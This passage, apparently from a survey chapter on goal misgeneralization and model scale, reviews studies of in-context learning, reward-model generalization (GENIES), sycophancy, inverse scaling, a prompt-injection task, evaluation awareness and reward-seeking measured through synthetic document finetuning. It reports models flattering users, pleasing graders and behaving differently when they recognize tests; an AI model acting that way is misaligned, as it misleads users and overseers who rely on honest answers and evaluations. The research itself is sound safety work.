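A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. This in-context learning lets researchers run experiments with ambiguous examples on models too large to retrain. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) uses it to compare models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters.

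Suppose a prompt labels red circles and red squares "dax" and blue squares "wug", and then asks about a blue circle. Color alone explains all the labels, so a model that follows a simple rule will answer "wug". A model that goes by resemblance will give the two labels about equally often, because the blue circle has the same shape as the red circles and the same color as the blue squares.

Language models may favor color or shape for other reasons, and the 70-billion-parameter model did favor color. Chan and colleagues corrected for this with prompts in which neither feature predicted the label better. They measured how much more often each model used a feature when that feature predicted the label. The smallest model relied almost entirely on resemblance, and larger models used rules more.

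They found no such trend when they trained smaller networks of the same type from scratch on artificial data. Adding layers did not make these networks use rules in context, but training them on examples that required a rule did. The researchers suggest that natural language contains many rule-like patterns and that only larger models learn them, but they say their artificial experiments may also have been too small.

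The prompts contained no counterexamples, so this is better evidence than the overlap studies provide that size itself changes what a model learns from ambiguous examples. But a simple rule isn't always the intended one. In CoinRun, "move right" is simpler than "find the coin and go to it", so an agent that favored simple rules would be more likely to learn the proxy.

### Flipped labels

An ordinary prompt with labeled examples is also ambiguous. A model shown film reviews marked "positive" and "negative" can follow the pattern in the examples or rely on what those words usually mean. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested which of these models do by swapping the labels in the examples but not in the answer key. A model that follows the swapped examples therefore scores below 50%.

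The results are averages over six two-class tasks, with 16 examples per class in each prompt. When the labels were swapped, small models hardly changed their answers, but large models changed many of theirs. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had followed the swapped examples every time with its usual accuracy, it would have scored 9.7%. Its actual score corresponds to following the examples on about 84% of the items and the usual meanings on the rest. OpenAI had not published the sizes of its newer models, but the trend also appeared in Google's PaLM family, whose three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) had the same training data.

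The small models' failure to follow swapped labels is at least partly a capability failure, so it doesn't show that they favor correct labels more than large models do. They had trouble learning any new pairing of inputs and labels from a prompt. When Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless ones such as "foo" and "bar", the small models did much worse than with ordinary labels, while the large models did nearly as well.

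The intended behavior depends on why the labels are swapped. A user who deliberately redefined the labels wants the model to follow the examples, but one who mixed up two spreadsheet columns would prefer that the model not follow them, or that it ask. The experiment has no user and no stated purpose, so its scores can count as progress toward following instructions or as movement away from giving correct answers.

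Instruction tuning had the opposite effect to scale on swapped labels. Instruction-tuned versions of PaLM were less likely than the original models to follow swapped labels, although they were better at learning meaningless ones. Comparing a small model without instruction tuning to a large one with it would combine the effects of scale and tuning, and might show no trend.

### Opposite rules from the same training data

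The results so far are mostly averages or medians over a few training runs. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, show how much variation between runs these can hide. They trained small language models from scratch on grammar tasks, repeating each experiment with 50 random seeds, which determine chance features of a run such as the network's starting parameters.

In one task, the model turns a statement into a question by moving an auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn does sing" becomes "Does my unicorn sing?" The training examples fit both a rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence and a rule that moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The first gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", and the second gives the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't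 sing move?"

Every model scored 100% on new examples that fitted both rules. On items where the rules disagreed, some runs kept switching between the rules throughout training, and the rest ended at either 0% or 100%. With certain mixtures of training data, models of the same size trained on the same data ended at 0% with some seeds and 100% with others.

Suppose that size has no effect, and that half the models of every size learn the goal and half learn the proxy. A researcher who trains one small and one large model will still find a quarter of the time that the small one learned the proxy and the large one learned the goal, which would look like a perfect transition with scale. Researchers often have just one model of each size because large models are expensive to train.

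The choice of rule also depended on examples that didn't contradict either one. Besides forming questions, training also included copying statements. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule for questions. When all of them had one, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", most seeds learned it. Qin and colleagues explain that such sentences push a model to represent grammatical structure, because neighboring words are no longer enough to predict the next one. Pretraining could have similar effects in large language models, and it is hard to check whether billions of words favor one of the two rules.

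### How far the trend toward the goal extends

An optimistic reading of these experiments is reasonable. With more pretraining, RoBERTa moved from surface features toward grammar. Larger BERT and RoBERTa models did better when word overlap was misleading, and larger models used simple rules more in prompts. Each change was toward the rule the researchers considered better. If this continues, scale will make models more likely to learn what their developers meant, even from ambiguous examples.

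Larger models may simply learn more from the examples they get, which would explain their success with rare counterexamples and their tendency to follow swapped labels. It wouldn't explain the results Warstadt and colleagues got without counterexamples, or those of Chan and colleagues. But the Warstadt results show a trend with the amount of pretraining data rather than model size, and the Chan results cover only three model sizes and involve no intended goal beyond a simple rule.

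The models are also old, and the fine-tuned ones are tiny by current standards, with at most 355 million parameters. Bandel and colleagues acknowledge that their models were already small when their paper came out. The tasks are simple too. A preference for grammar over title case may not carry over to a preference for truth over what sounds true, a proxy that itself takes considerable skill to follow.

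A more basic difficulty is that the experimenters chose which proxies to test, and a model can abandon one of these for another that nobody tested. HANS, for example, targets three proxies. The first is word overlap. The second is the assumption that a sentence implies any unbroken run of words inside it. A model using this second proxy would correctly deny that "The editor thanked the author" implies "The author thanked the editor", because the word order differs. But it would wrongly conclude from "The nurse beside the pilot slept" that the pilot slept. The third proxy is narrower still and accepts only runs that form complete phrases or clauses.

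Bandel and colleagues found that RoBERTa-large averaged 96% on the overlap part of HANS, which they describe as practically solved. Bhargava and colleagues found that the same model averaged 82% across all three parts. If the parts count equally and the model also scored 96% on overlap in the second study, it averaged only about 75% on the other two. Training differed between the two studies, and the items in those two parts may be harder. But a model that had moved from a crude proxy to a better one could also produce these scores.

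## Tests that probe reward models and assistants for named proxies

Researchers are less likely to miss a proxy if they test the same model for many proxies. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) did this for reward models of four sizes in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, and also ran held-out tests on the same models. The two kinds of test showed different trends as model size increased.

### Extreme shifts and probing shifts

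Clymer and colleagues built their reward models from LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. They replaced each model's final layer with a new one that gives a response a single score, then fine-tuned the model on pairs of responses to the same instruction, one better than the other. They tested whether the reward model could pick the better response in pairs from a different dataset. They call each combination of a training and a test dataset a distribution shift, and made 69 of them, many with responses written by ChatGPT.

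The shifts that the researchers call extreme are meant only to be large, and none targets a particular proxy. In one, a reward model trained on Python problems has to judge answers about US history. Others go from easy puzzles to hard ones, from English to Spanish, or from ordinary Python to a version with altered syntax. These extreme shifts are the held-out tests.

In a probing shift, the test consists of conflict items for a named proxy. Several probing shifts test for human-like behavior that a developer wouldn't want, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, repeating a common misconception or disobeying an instruction for money. In a simplified example, an instruction to name an animal that barks, without answering in capitals, also mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Others test for reliance on accidental cues. In one, the better response is always the shorter one in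 training and always the longer one in the test.

### Dividing accuracy by ability

A reward model trained on English might do badly in Spanish only because it knows little Spanish. To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues also train a copy of the base model on up to 650 examples from the test's own dataset, and take its accuracy as a measure of what the model can do. If *S* is the accuracy after training on the original data and *T* is the accuracy after training on the test's data, then

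elicitation = *S* / *T*.

Training on the test's data can also teach a shortcut. In the sycophancy items, for example, the right answers always appeared with particular prompts, so the researchers measured *T* on a version without those prompts.

On pairs that offered a reward for disobeying, the 30-billion-parameter model picked the obedient response 45.6% of the time after training on mathematics and 91.9% of the time after training on such pairs. Its elicitation, the first figure divided by the second, was about 50%.

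An elicitation of 0.456 / 0.919, or 50%, is worse than chance. A model that guesses gets half the pairs right, so its elicitation is 0.5 / 0.919, or 54%, because the formula counts lucky guesses as elicited ability. If we subtract chance from both accuracies, we get (0.456 − 0.5) / (0.919 − 0.5) = −0.11, so training on mathematics did nothing to bring out the ability that the model evidently had.

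Clymer and colleagues report several such combinations, in which the training data come from the extreme shifts and the test from the probing ones:

| Training data | Test | Accuracy (*S*) | Tuned on the test's data (*T*) | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Rewards for disobeying | 45.6% | 91.9% | 50% |
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12.4% | 100% | 12% |
| Python problems | Common misconceptions | 58.8% | 93.9% | 63% |
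| Python problems | Requests for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 95.2% | 45% |
| Visual-pattern puzzles | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 100% | 13% |
| Visual-pattern puzzles | Mimicking a user's mistake | 94.4% | 96.8% | 98% |

An elicitation of 12% or 13% can't come from guessing. The reward model trained on US history had learned something that usually made it prefer the helpful response, even when the instruction asked for an unhelpful one. But the last row is a clear success, so an average over probing shifts can be close to chance because strong failures and strong successes offset each other.

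### A preference for likely text

The 30-billion-parameter reward model averaged about 85% elicitation over the extreme shifts and 53% over the probing shifts. In one extreme shift, training on Python problems gave 87% on US history. Tuned accuracy was close to 100% on most shifts, so subtracting chance would turn the two averages into roughly 70% and 6%. Testing only the extreme shifts would have suggested that the reward model had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction.

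To find out what the reward model had learned instead, Clymer and colleagues compared it with a simple rule that involves no fine-tuning. The rule picks the response with lower perplexity, which is the one to which the original language model assigns a higher probability, averaged over tokens. The reward model agreed with the rule on 70% of the test examples, more often than it chose the correct response (66%).

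The agreement is too high to be a coincidence. Suppose the rule is right on a share *z* of the examples and its mistakes have nothing to do with the reward model's. The two then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on a share

0.66*z* + 0.34(1 − *z*) = 0.34 + 0.32*z*

of the examples. Even with *z* = 1 this is only 66%, so the reward model and the rule must tend to make the same mistakes.

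On the probing shifts, fine-tuning hardly improved on guessing. The researchers measured the gain over the rule with what they call differential elicitation, (*S* − *Z*) / *T*, where *Z* is the rule's accuracy. Fine-tuning averaged 0.09 and random guessing 0.08. On the extreme shifts, fine-tuning averaged 0.07 and random guessing −0.24. The rule alone did quite well on the extreme shifts, so much of the reward model's success there may have required little understanding of instructions.

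### Why probability may not be the cue

One explanation is that probability was a spurious cue in training. An answer can be wrong in more ways than it can be right, so a good answer is often easier to predict. In the training data, choosing the more probable response picked the better one 78% of the time for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing ones. A reward model could have learned this rule from those examples and applied it to the test.

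Clymer and colleagues tested whether the reward models had learned the rule from the training data, and doubted that they had. If they had, models trained on data where the rule worked better should have shared more of its mistakes, but the correlation was only 0.2. The researchers also trained models on datasets where the rule was usually wrong. A model using the cue should then have learned to prefer improbable text, but the models' test accuracy showed no clear relation to the rule's in either direction. This second check is less conclusive because those datasets were narrow and contained other obvious cues.

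Two other explanations are more clearly wrong. Pretraining inclines a language model that generates text toward likely text, but these reward models had a new final layer with random starting values, so they could have learned to prefer unlikely text just as easily. Difficulty doesn't explain the shared mistakes either, because the models could do nearly all the tests after training on each test's data, and this measure of ability hardly correlated with how well they generalized.

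The researchers suggest that features common in pretraining text are more salient to a model. One such feature is an agreeable, helpful, human-like manner, which makes text probable even if the model doesn't track probability itself. They describe their evidence for this as weak, but the suggestion would explain some cases that the rule doesn't. On the questions with a tempting wrong answer, the rule picked the right one 36.8% of the time and the reward model trained on puzzles only 13.2%, so something other than probability must have led the reward model to the wrong answers.

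### The trend from 3 to 30 billion parameters

Clymer and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of 3, 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. On the extreme shifts, larger reward models generalized better, and their accuracy rose faster than the rule's. On the probing shifts, accuracy did not improve on average.

Larger reward models did better on new tasks, but their mistakes gave no sign that they relied less on likely text. Among examples that either the reward model or the rule got wrong, the share that both got wrong increased with size. This increase doesn't prove that larger models relied more on likely text, because both also became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes may have been concentrated in the same difficult examples.

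Model size mattered less than the choice of shift. Across the 69 shifts, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy correlated at 0.95 with the 13-billion model's and at 0.74 with the 3-billion model's. Developers could therefore look for many of these failures in a small model first. However, all four sizes lie within a factor of ten, and the smallest model came from a separate project, OpenLLaMA.

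A few counterexamples often mattered more than model size. When the researchers replaced 6 of 650 training examples with ones from the test's dataset, generalization changed completely for most of the shifts they tried. But in the shift from short to long responses, the 30-billion-parameter model kept preferring shorter responses even when 10% of its training examples came from the long-response dataset. It had learned its training data almost perfectly, and the researchers think it may have memorized the counterexamples, as the reward models in the study by Verhoeven and colleagues did.

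Clymer and colleagues list several limits. They tested reward models, and models that write their own answers may generalize differently. A policy trained on a reward model's scores can exploit the reward model's weak points, so average accuracy isn't enough. People can judge all of the tasks, so a model could do well by imitating human judgment, and its success might not extend to tasks beyond human ability. Their measure of ability is also imperfect, because training on the test's data can teach a model a new skill. A high score after such training doesn't show that the model has a general concept of following instructions.

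### Sycophancy in larger models

Researchers have tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user at the expense of a sound answer, across model sizes more often than any other proxy. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) asked Google's PaLM models about politics, philosophy and language research after a user had stated a view. Agreement with the user increased by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Instruction tuning increased it further. According to Wei and colleagues' summary, Perez and colleagues (2022) had already found in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that sycophancy increased with size in Anthropic's models of up to 52 billion parameters.

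Wei and colleagues see no clear reason why scale should make a model more inclined to agree, but they mention that larger models may be better at working out which answer matches the user's view. That would make them more competent at following the proxy. Sycophancy also didn't rise with scale in every model family. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 rerun of one of the opinion tests on OpenAI's models, in which the base models showed little or no sycophancy and only later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

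Political questions have no correct answer, so Wei and colleagues also used 2,500 false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. When the user expressed no opinion, every instruction-tuned model but the smallest rejected nearly all of them. When the user claimed to agree with the sum, models of all sizes tended to agree. For the larger models this can't be a capability failure, since they rejected the same sums when the user gave no opinion.

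The researchers then fine-tuned the models on simple claims about text, each paired with a user's opinion that was unrelated to whether the claim was true. Although this training contained no mathematics, the larger models then rejected the false sums almost every time, while the 8-billion-parameter model always agreed with the false sums. Training worked best when the researchers left out claims that a model couldn't judge without the opinion, since those examples can only teach it to guess. The training examples all used one template, close to the format of the sums test, and agreement with the user fell by only 4.7 to 10.0% on the opinion questions. The larger models may therefore have learned to ignore opinions mainly in a familiar format.

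Sycophancy can also come from the feedback. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 human comparisons of responses and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. They didn't compare model sizes, but they tested the preference model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2. For each of 266 misconceptions, they used it to choose between a persuasive response that agreed with the user and a truthful one.

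When the truthful response was a bare correction, the preference model chose the sycophantic one 95% of the time. The lack of detail probably explains part of this, because the model usually preferred a truthful response that also explained the mistake. On the hardest misconceptions, it still chose the sycophantic response over the explained correction 45% of the time. When the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation it was scoring, it chose truthful responses more often, so it had some ability to tell the responses apart that it didn't use by default.

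### Scale trends that reversed

The *Inverse Scaling Prize* was a public contest for tasks on which larger language models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, report that 11 of the 99 entries won prizes. The organizers measured scale mainly by training computation, which increases with both model size and the amount of training text.

In one of the winning tasks, Hindsight Neglect, a prompt gives ten examples of people who took a bet and asks whether each made the right decision. In every example, good bets won and bad bets lost. The final question breaks this pattern with a man who won a bet that gave him a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. The right answer is that he shouldn't have taken the bet, but judging by the outcome also fits all ten examples.

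Small models guessed, but larger ones scored well below chance, which suggests that they had become able to follow the pattern in the outcomes. McKenzie and colleagues connect this result to goal misgeneralization, as they do for a rounding task in which some larger models competently rounded to a number of decimal places when the question asked for significant digits. More capable models scored worse on both tasks, as the calculation at the start predicts for a model that follows a proxy on conflict items.

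In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2023) ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, kept falling on four, and improved throughout on one. They tentatively suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor, and large ones can ignore it and do the real task.

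Adding a single worked example to the same prompts turned the four remaining declines into flat or U-shaped curves. By the standard of Shah and colleagues, this suggests that the largest models had some of the ability the tasks required but had been doing something else. An example also clarifies what the question means, so we can't tell from this result whether the models had followed the wrong target or misread the request.

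Wei and colleagues note that on several tasks with U-shaped scaling, the largest model was still no better than the smallest, so a U-shape does not always show a recovery. In a logic task called Modus Tollens, the correct answer to every question was "Yes". Small models often scored near 100% and larger ones near 0%, which could reflect a change in the answer they favored more than in their reasoning.

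On the Prompt Injection task, the trend reversed in the opposite direction. The prompt tells the model to repeat or capitalize sentences and to ignore any commands inside them. Performance first improved with scale as models learned to copy the sentence, then got worse as they became good enough at following instructions to obey the embedded command. Someone who tested only the smaller models would have predicted steady progress, just as a test of medium-sized models on Hindsight Neglect would have led them to predict steady decline.

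### Probing tests of recent models

The most informative recent series is from De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested 56 open models from six families, with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters, on questions with one correct answer and one plausible false one. To separate sycophancy from ignorance, they kept only questions that a model could answer correctly without pressure. They then added a prompt that favored the false answer and counted how often the model switched.

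A claimed expert endorsement made models switch answers 55% of the time, and an offer of money for the wrong answer made them switch 33% of the time. Models switched 17% of the time when the user was very unsure of the false answer and 47% of the time when the user was very sure. Prompts that mentioned a user's status or a reward without favoring any answer had almost no effect.

Larger models were generally less vulnerable. Instruction tuning often made small models switch more and usually made large ones switch less. In PaLM, by contrast, agreement rose with size, but on opinions. On factual questions, De Marez and colleagues describe earlier findings on size as mixed, with some studies reporting improvement, one finding larger Llama 2 chat models easier to influence, and another finding no clear relation.

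Their main contribution is to explain how a lower switching rate can hide a larger effect of pressure. Let *M* be the log-odds by which a model favors the true answer before any pressure, and let *P* be how far the pressure moves those log-odds toward the false answer. The model switches if *P* is greater than *M*. Suppose a small model has *M* = 1 and *P* = 1.5, and a larger one has *M* = 3 and *P* = 2. Only the small model switches, although the pressure moved the larger one further.

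This is roughly what happened with the base models, which favored the truth more strongly as size increased but also became slightly more sensitive to pressure. Among instruction-tuned models, the larger ones favored the truth more strongly and were less sensitive to pressure. Only the fall in sensitivity is evidence that a model gives the user's claim less weight. A model that knows the answer better also makes fewer mistakes, but it can remain just as deferential on questions where it is unsure.

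Two smaller comparisons also found less sycophancy in larger models. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that resistance to sycophancy increased with size across five Qwen models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. But one 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.1 for resistance and another, from a later generation, scored 6.4, so training also mattered a great deal. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy in small vision-language models that scored fantasy characters. The reported significance level implies that it tested only six models.

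The gap that Clymer and colleagues found between the two kinds of shift has therefore narrowed for at least one proxy, since larger recent models usually resist false claims better. Progress elsewhere is less clear. De Marez and colleagues cite MASK, a benchmark of thirty leading models that separates a model's beliefs from its statements under pressure. Larger models were more accurate on MASK but not more honest, which resembles the gap Clymer and colleagues found. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date instead of size and found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. Every model it tested gave users more considerations for their view than against it.

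None of these studies repeats the full comparison in GENIES across both kinds of shift and several sizes of reward model. The closest recent evidence on reward models comes from the two Qwen3 models discussed earlier. The larger one improved mainly when style favored the wrong answer, which is better than the flat trend in GENIES but concerns only one kind of proxy.

### Misreading the instruction

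A test item may measure how a model interprets an unusual request, in which case the answer may reveal little about the model's goal. If a mathematics professor says that 1 + 1 = 956446, a model might interpret the claim as a joke or special notation. Wei and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models may fail to distinguish a user's opinions from instructions. If so, a model that agrees with the professor has mistaken an opinion for an instruction and is trying to follow it. Larger models could then appear more sycophantic because they detect more of what a user seems to want.

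For some items, the wording contributes to the problem. McKenzie and colleagues concede that one task in their contest asks for a sequence "ending unexpectedly" without saying what would count as unexpected. Another asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The researchers scored "fonder" as wrong, but a model could have continued after that word and still ended the quote with "heavy".

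They had people answer at least 50 items from each task, and the answers matched the official ones 98 to 100% of the time, which shows that the intended reading was the obvious one to a person. Clymer and colleagues take a similar precaution by defining instruction-following as avoiding egregious violations under any commonsense reading. The offer of $100 for an answer in capitals meets this standard, because no sensible reading of the instruction permits capitals. The objection is weak there but more serious for sycophancy, where taking account of what the user says is often correct.

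*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that deference to users is one case of a model revising its answers when new information appears in its prompt. This revision is a failure when the model gives a claim more weight than its support warrants. When a reliable source contradicted the user in the same prompt, models more often sided with the source, which would not happen if they were only deferring to the user. Interventions against sycophancy may therefore also make models less responsive to good evidence.

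Yao and colleagues found behavior of this kind in 13 models with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of training. Even before alignment training, a claim influenced a model more when the prompt attributed it to a professor than to an unreliable source. Giving the professor more weight is reasonable if the model is unsure of the answer, so it would be a mistake to count every change of answer as pursuit of a proxy.

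But they also tested what happens when a user objects after the model has answered, and the charitable interpretation fits those results less well. If a model treated the objection as evidence, it should mostly change answers it only weakly preferred. For example, an objection that shifted the log-odds by 2 would reverse a preference of 1 but not a preference of 4. When the user named an alternative answer, though, most of the models with alignment training changed strongly preferred answers about as often as weakly preferred ones. Yao and colleagues interpret this as compliance. The models are all of similar size, so the result doesn't show whether larger ones comply less.

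## Changing and reading what a model believes about its grader

A model's grader is the automated process that scores its outputs in training or testing. Testing whether a model is trying to please its grader is harder than testing for sycophancy toward a user, because wherever the grading is sound, pleasing the grader and pursuing the intended goal lead to the same behavior. For example, if the grader checks every date in a summary against the article, a summarizer that aims only at a high score will still get the dates right.

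Training can't easily remove this proxy either. In the maze games described earlier, a mouse that ran to the corner lost reward whenever the cheese was somewhere else, so training on enough of those levels corrected it. But a model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards never loses reward this way, because every penalty comes from the grader.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this tendency reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behavior. High scores alone don't make a model reward-seeking, since the CoinRun agent earned plenty of reward in training without any concept of a grader. A summarizer would be reward-seeking if it wrote at length because it expected the grader to reward length, and stopped once it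 learned otherwise, but not if it wrote at length out of habit because long summaries had scored well.

### Passing a test by recognizing it

A conflict item for reward-seeking has to suggest that the grader rewards something the developers don't want, for example by mentioning a grader that gives extra credit for exact-looking dates. But the researchers score the test by the intended goal, so a model that recognizes the test may conclude that the researchers are its real graders and give the intended answer for that reason.

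Let *r* be the share of these items on which a reward-seeking model recognizes the test, and let *c* again be its competence. It gives the intended answer with chance *c* on the items it recognizes and 1 − *c* on the others, so it scores

*rc* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*).

With *c* = 0.95, the score is 0.23 if the model recognizes 20% of the items and 0.86 if it recognizes 90%. If larger models recognize more tests, their scores could rise by this much without any change in what they pursue. The same rise on conflict items would normally count as good evidence that larger models had learned the intended goal.

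Højmark and colleagues found examples of this reasoning. In a prompt where the grader's preference conflicted with the users', one model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. GPT-5.5 treated a similar prompt as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. But when a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, and stray text in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, the model answered 4. These hand-picked transcripts don't show how common either response is, but they do show why a good answer can't rule out reward-seeking.

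### Whether larger models recognize tests more often

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It differs from reward-seeking, since a model can notice a test without changing its behavior. It is already a practical problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of one leading model because the model's outputs so often mentioned being tested.

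Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that evaluation awareness increases with model size along a power law. They studied models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters using a linear probe, a simple detector applied to a model's internal activity. They built each probe by averaging a layer's activity over prompts from a test context and over prompts from ordinary use, then taking the difference between the two averages as a direction. A probe works if new prompts of the two kinds fall at different points along this direction. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random prompt of one kind above a random prompt of the other, which is 0.5 for guessing.

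Chaudhary and colleagues left Alibaba's Qwen models out of their main analysis, partly because Qwen had reportedly seen other benchmarks in training. The Qwen results, which they put in an appendix, did not rise with size. They also had only two sizes each of the Llama and Phi models. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested more sizes within a family and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use:

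| Model | Parameters | Best probe score | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
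| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |

The probe score goes up and down in Qwen, and both measures fall steadily in Gemma 2. Manek checked whether the Qwen and Gemma models had memorized the benchmark and found no sign of it. The families don't fully overlap with those in the earlier study, which used Gemma 3, so the power law may hold for some families. But it isn't general enough to predict a new model's evaluation awareness from its size.

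The two measures also disagree for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which has the best probe score in its family and the worst accuracy when asked. Researchers can recover information from a model's activity with a probe, but the model may not use that information. The layer with the strongest signal also changed, from near the end of the network in the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen models to the first few layers in the two largest. Both studies therefore used the best layer for each model. This gives deeper models more chances to score high by luck, which would favor a rising trend.

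Size may also change which clues a model uses. Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to classify prompts and explain their answers (*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*). In models under 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons were about surface features, such as a multiple-choice layout or obviously made-up names. In the largest models, about 60% were about surface features and about 35% were about the prompt's purpose or a benchmark the model remembered.

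Rewriting prompts to look more natural changed the model's classification from "test" to "real use" 56% of the time for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 40.5% for the 12-billion one, so a rewrite that works on a small model may not work on a larger one. Directly altering internal activity worked better on the larger model (39% against 15.5%). However, the models had to choose between two labels, which doesn't show that they would have suspected a test without being asked. The explanations they gave may also not reflect how they reached their answers, as Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge.

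The share *r* in the calculation could therefore rise, fall or fluctuate with model size, depending on the model family and the test. One way to avoid this problem is to change what a model believes about its grader before the test, so that the test itself doesn't mention a grader's preference.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, did this with a method called synthetic document finetuning. They trained a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbook pages that treat a claim as established fact. Here, a model believes a claim if it answers questions and acts as though the claim were true. The researchers chose odd claims on purpose and expected a model to doubt them if it read them in a prompt.

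The main experiments were about choices of programming style that have no right answer. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list in one line with a list comprehension or add items one at a time in a for-loop. The experiment had four steps.

1. Write a description of a world in which the grader prefers comprehensions, and another in which the developer prefers for-loops. Write a further pair with the preferences swapped.
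2. Have a language model expand each description into about 4,600 documents.
3. Finetune one copy of the model under study on the first pair and another copy on the swapped pair.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

OpenAI's leadership represented the developer. In other runs, the opposing side was the community of AI coding assistant users or a fictional European Union law. The researchers included the law as a control because a model has little reason to care about it when coding. They repeated the experiment with two more style choices, one between single and double quotation marks and the other between two ways of handling errors.

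The documents described what each party preferred but never how an AI model responded. This matters because models can pick up behavior from descriptions alone. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found in preliminary work that training on documents discussing Claude's tendency to exploit flawed rewards could make such behavior more or less common, even without demonstrations. If Højmark and colleagues had described models that obey graders, the finetuned copies might simply have imitated them.

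### Why one belief is ambiguous

A simpler experiment would change only the belief about the grader. If a model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and starts to write more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users want comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues call the second possibility belief transfer, and saw it in early experiments. After one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a European law that required comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must support the law and began to use comprehensions.

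A calculation shows how the opposing party removes the ambiguity. Let *b* be a model's usual log-odds of writing a comprehension. Each party's preference shifts the log-odds in the direction that party prefers, by *g* for the grader and *u* for the user. Model A responds only to the grader's preference (*g* = 1, *u* = 0), and model B responds only to the user's (*g* = 0, *u* = 1).

If the documents mention only the grader, model A's log-odds are *b* + 1 in one copy and *b* − 1 in the other, a gap of 2. If model B assumes that users agree with the grader, it has the same gap. When the documents also give the user the opposite preference, the log-odds are *b* + *g* − *u* in one copy and *b* − *g* + *u* in the other. The gap is then

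2(*g* − *u*),

which is 2 for model A and −2 for model B. The usual rate *b* cancels out. So does any general increase in comprehensions that comes from reading so much about them.

The researchers' own measure has the same form. If *R* is the share of a copy's programs that have feature *f*, *G* is the grader and *D* is the opposing party, the gap is

Δ = logit *R*(*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers not-*f*) − logit *R*(*G* prefers not-*f*, *D* prefers *f*),

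where logit *R* is the log-odds of the feature. A positive gap means that the grader's preference has more influence than the other party's. Log-odds are useful here because a feature that already appears in 98% of programs can gain at most two percentage points, however much the model cares. The researchers also smoothed the rates slightly, since a rate of exactly 0 or 100% would make the log-odds infinite.

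### Models trained to please a known party

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose target they already knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. They then applied the procedure to each version on four sets of programming tasks.

On short Python problems, every version followed the preferences of the party it had been trained to please. When documents set the grader against the user, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them than when the user did. On the other three sets of tasks, the grader and leadership versions again behaved as expected, but the version trained to please the user on average slightly favored the grader's preferences when the two disagreed.

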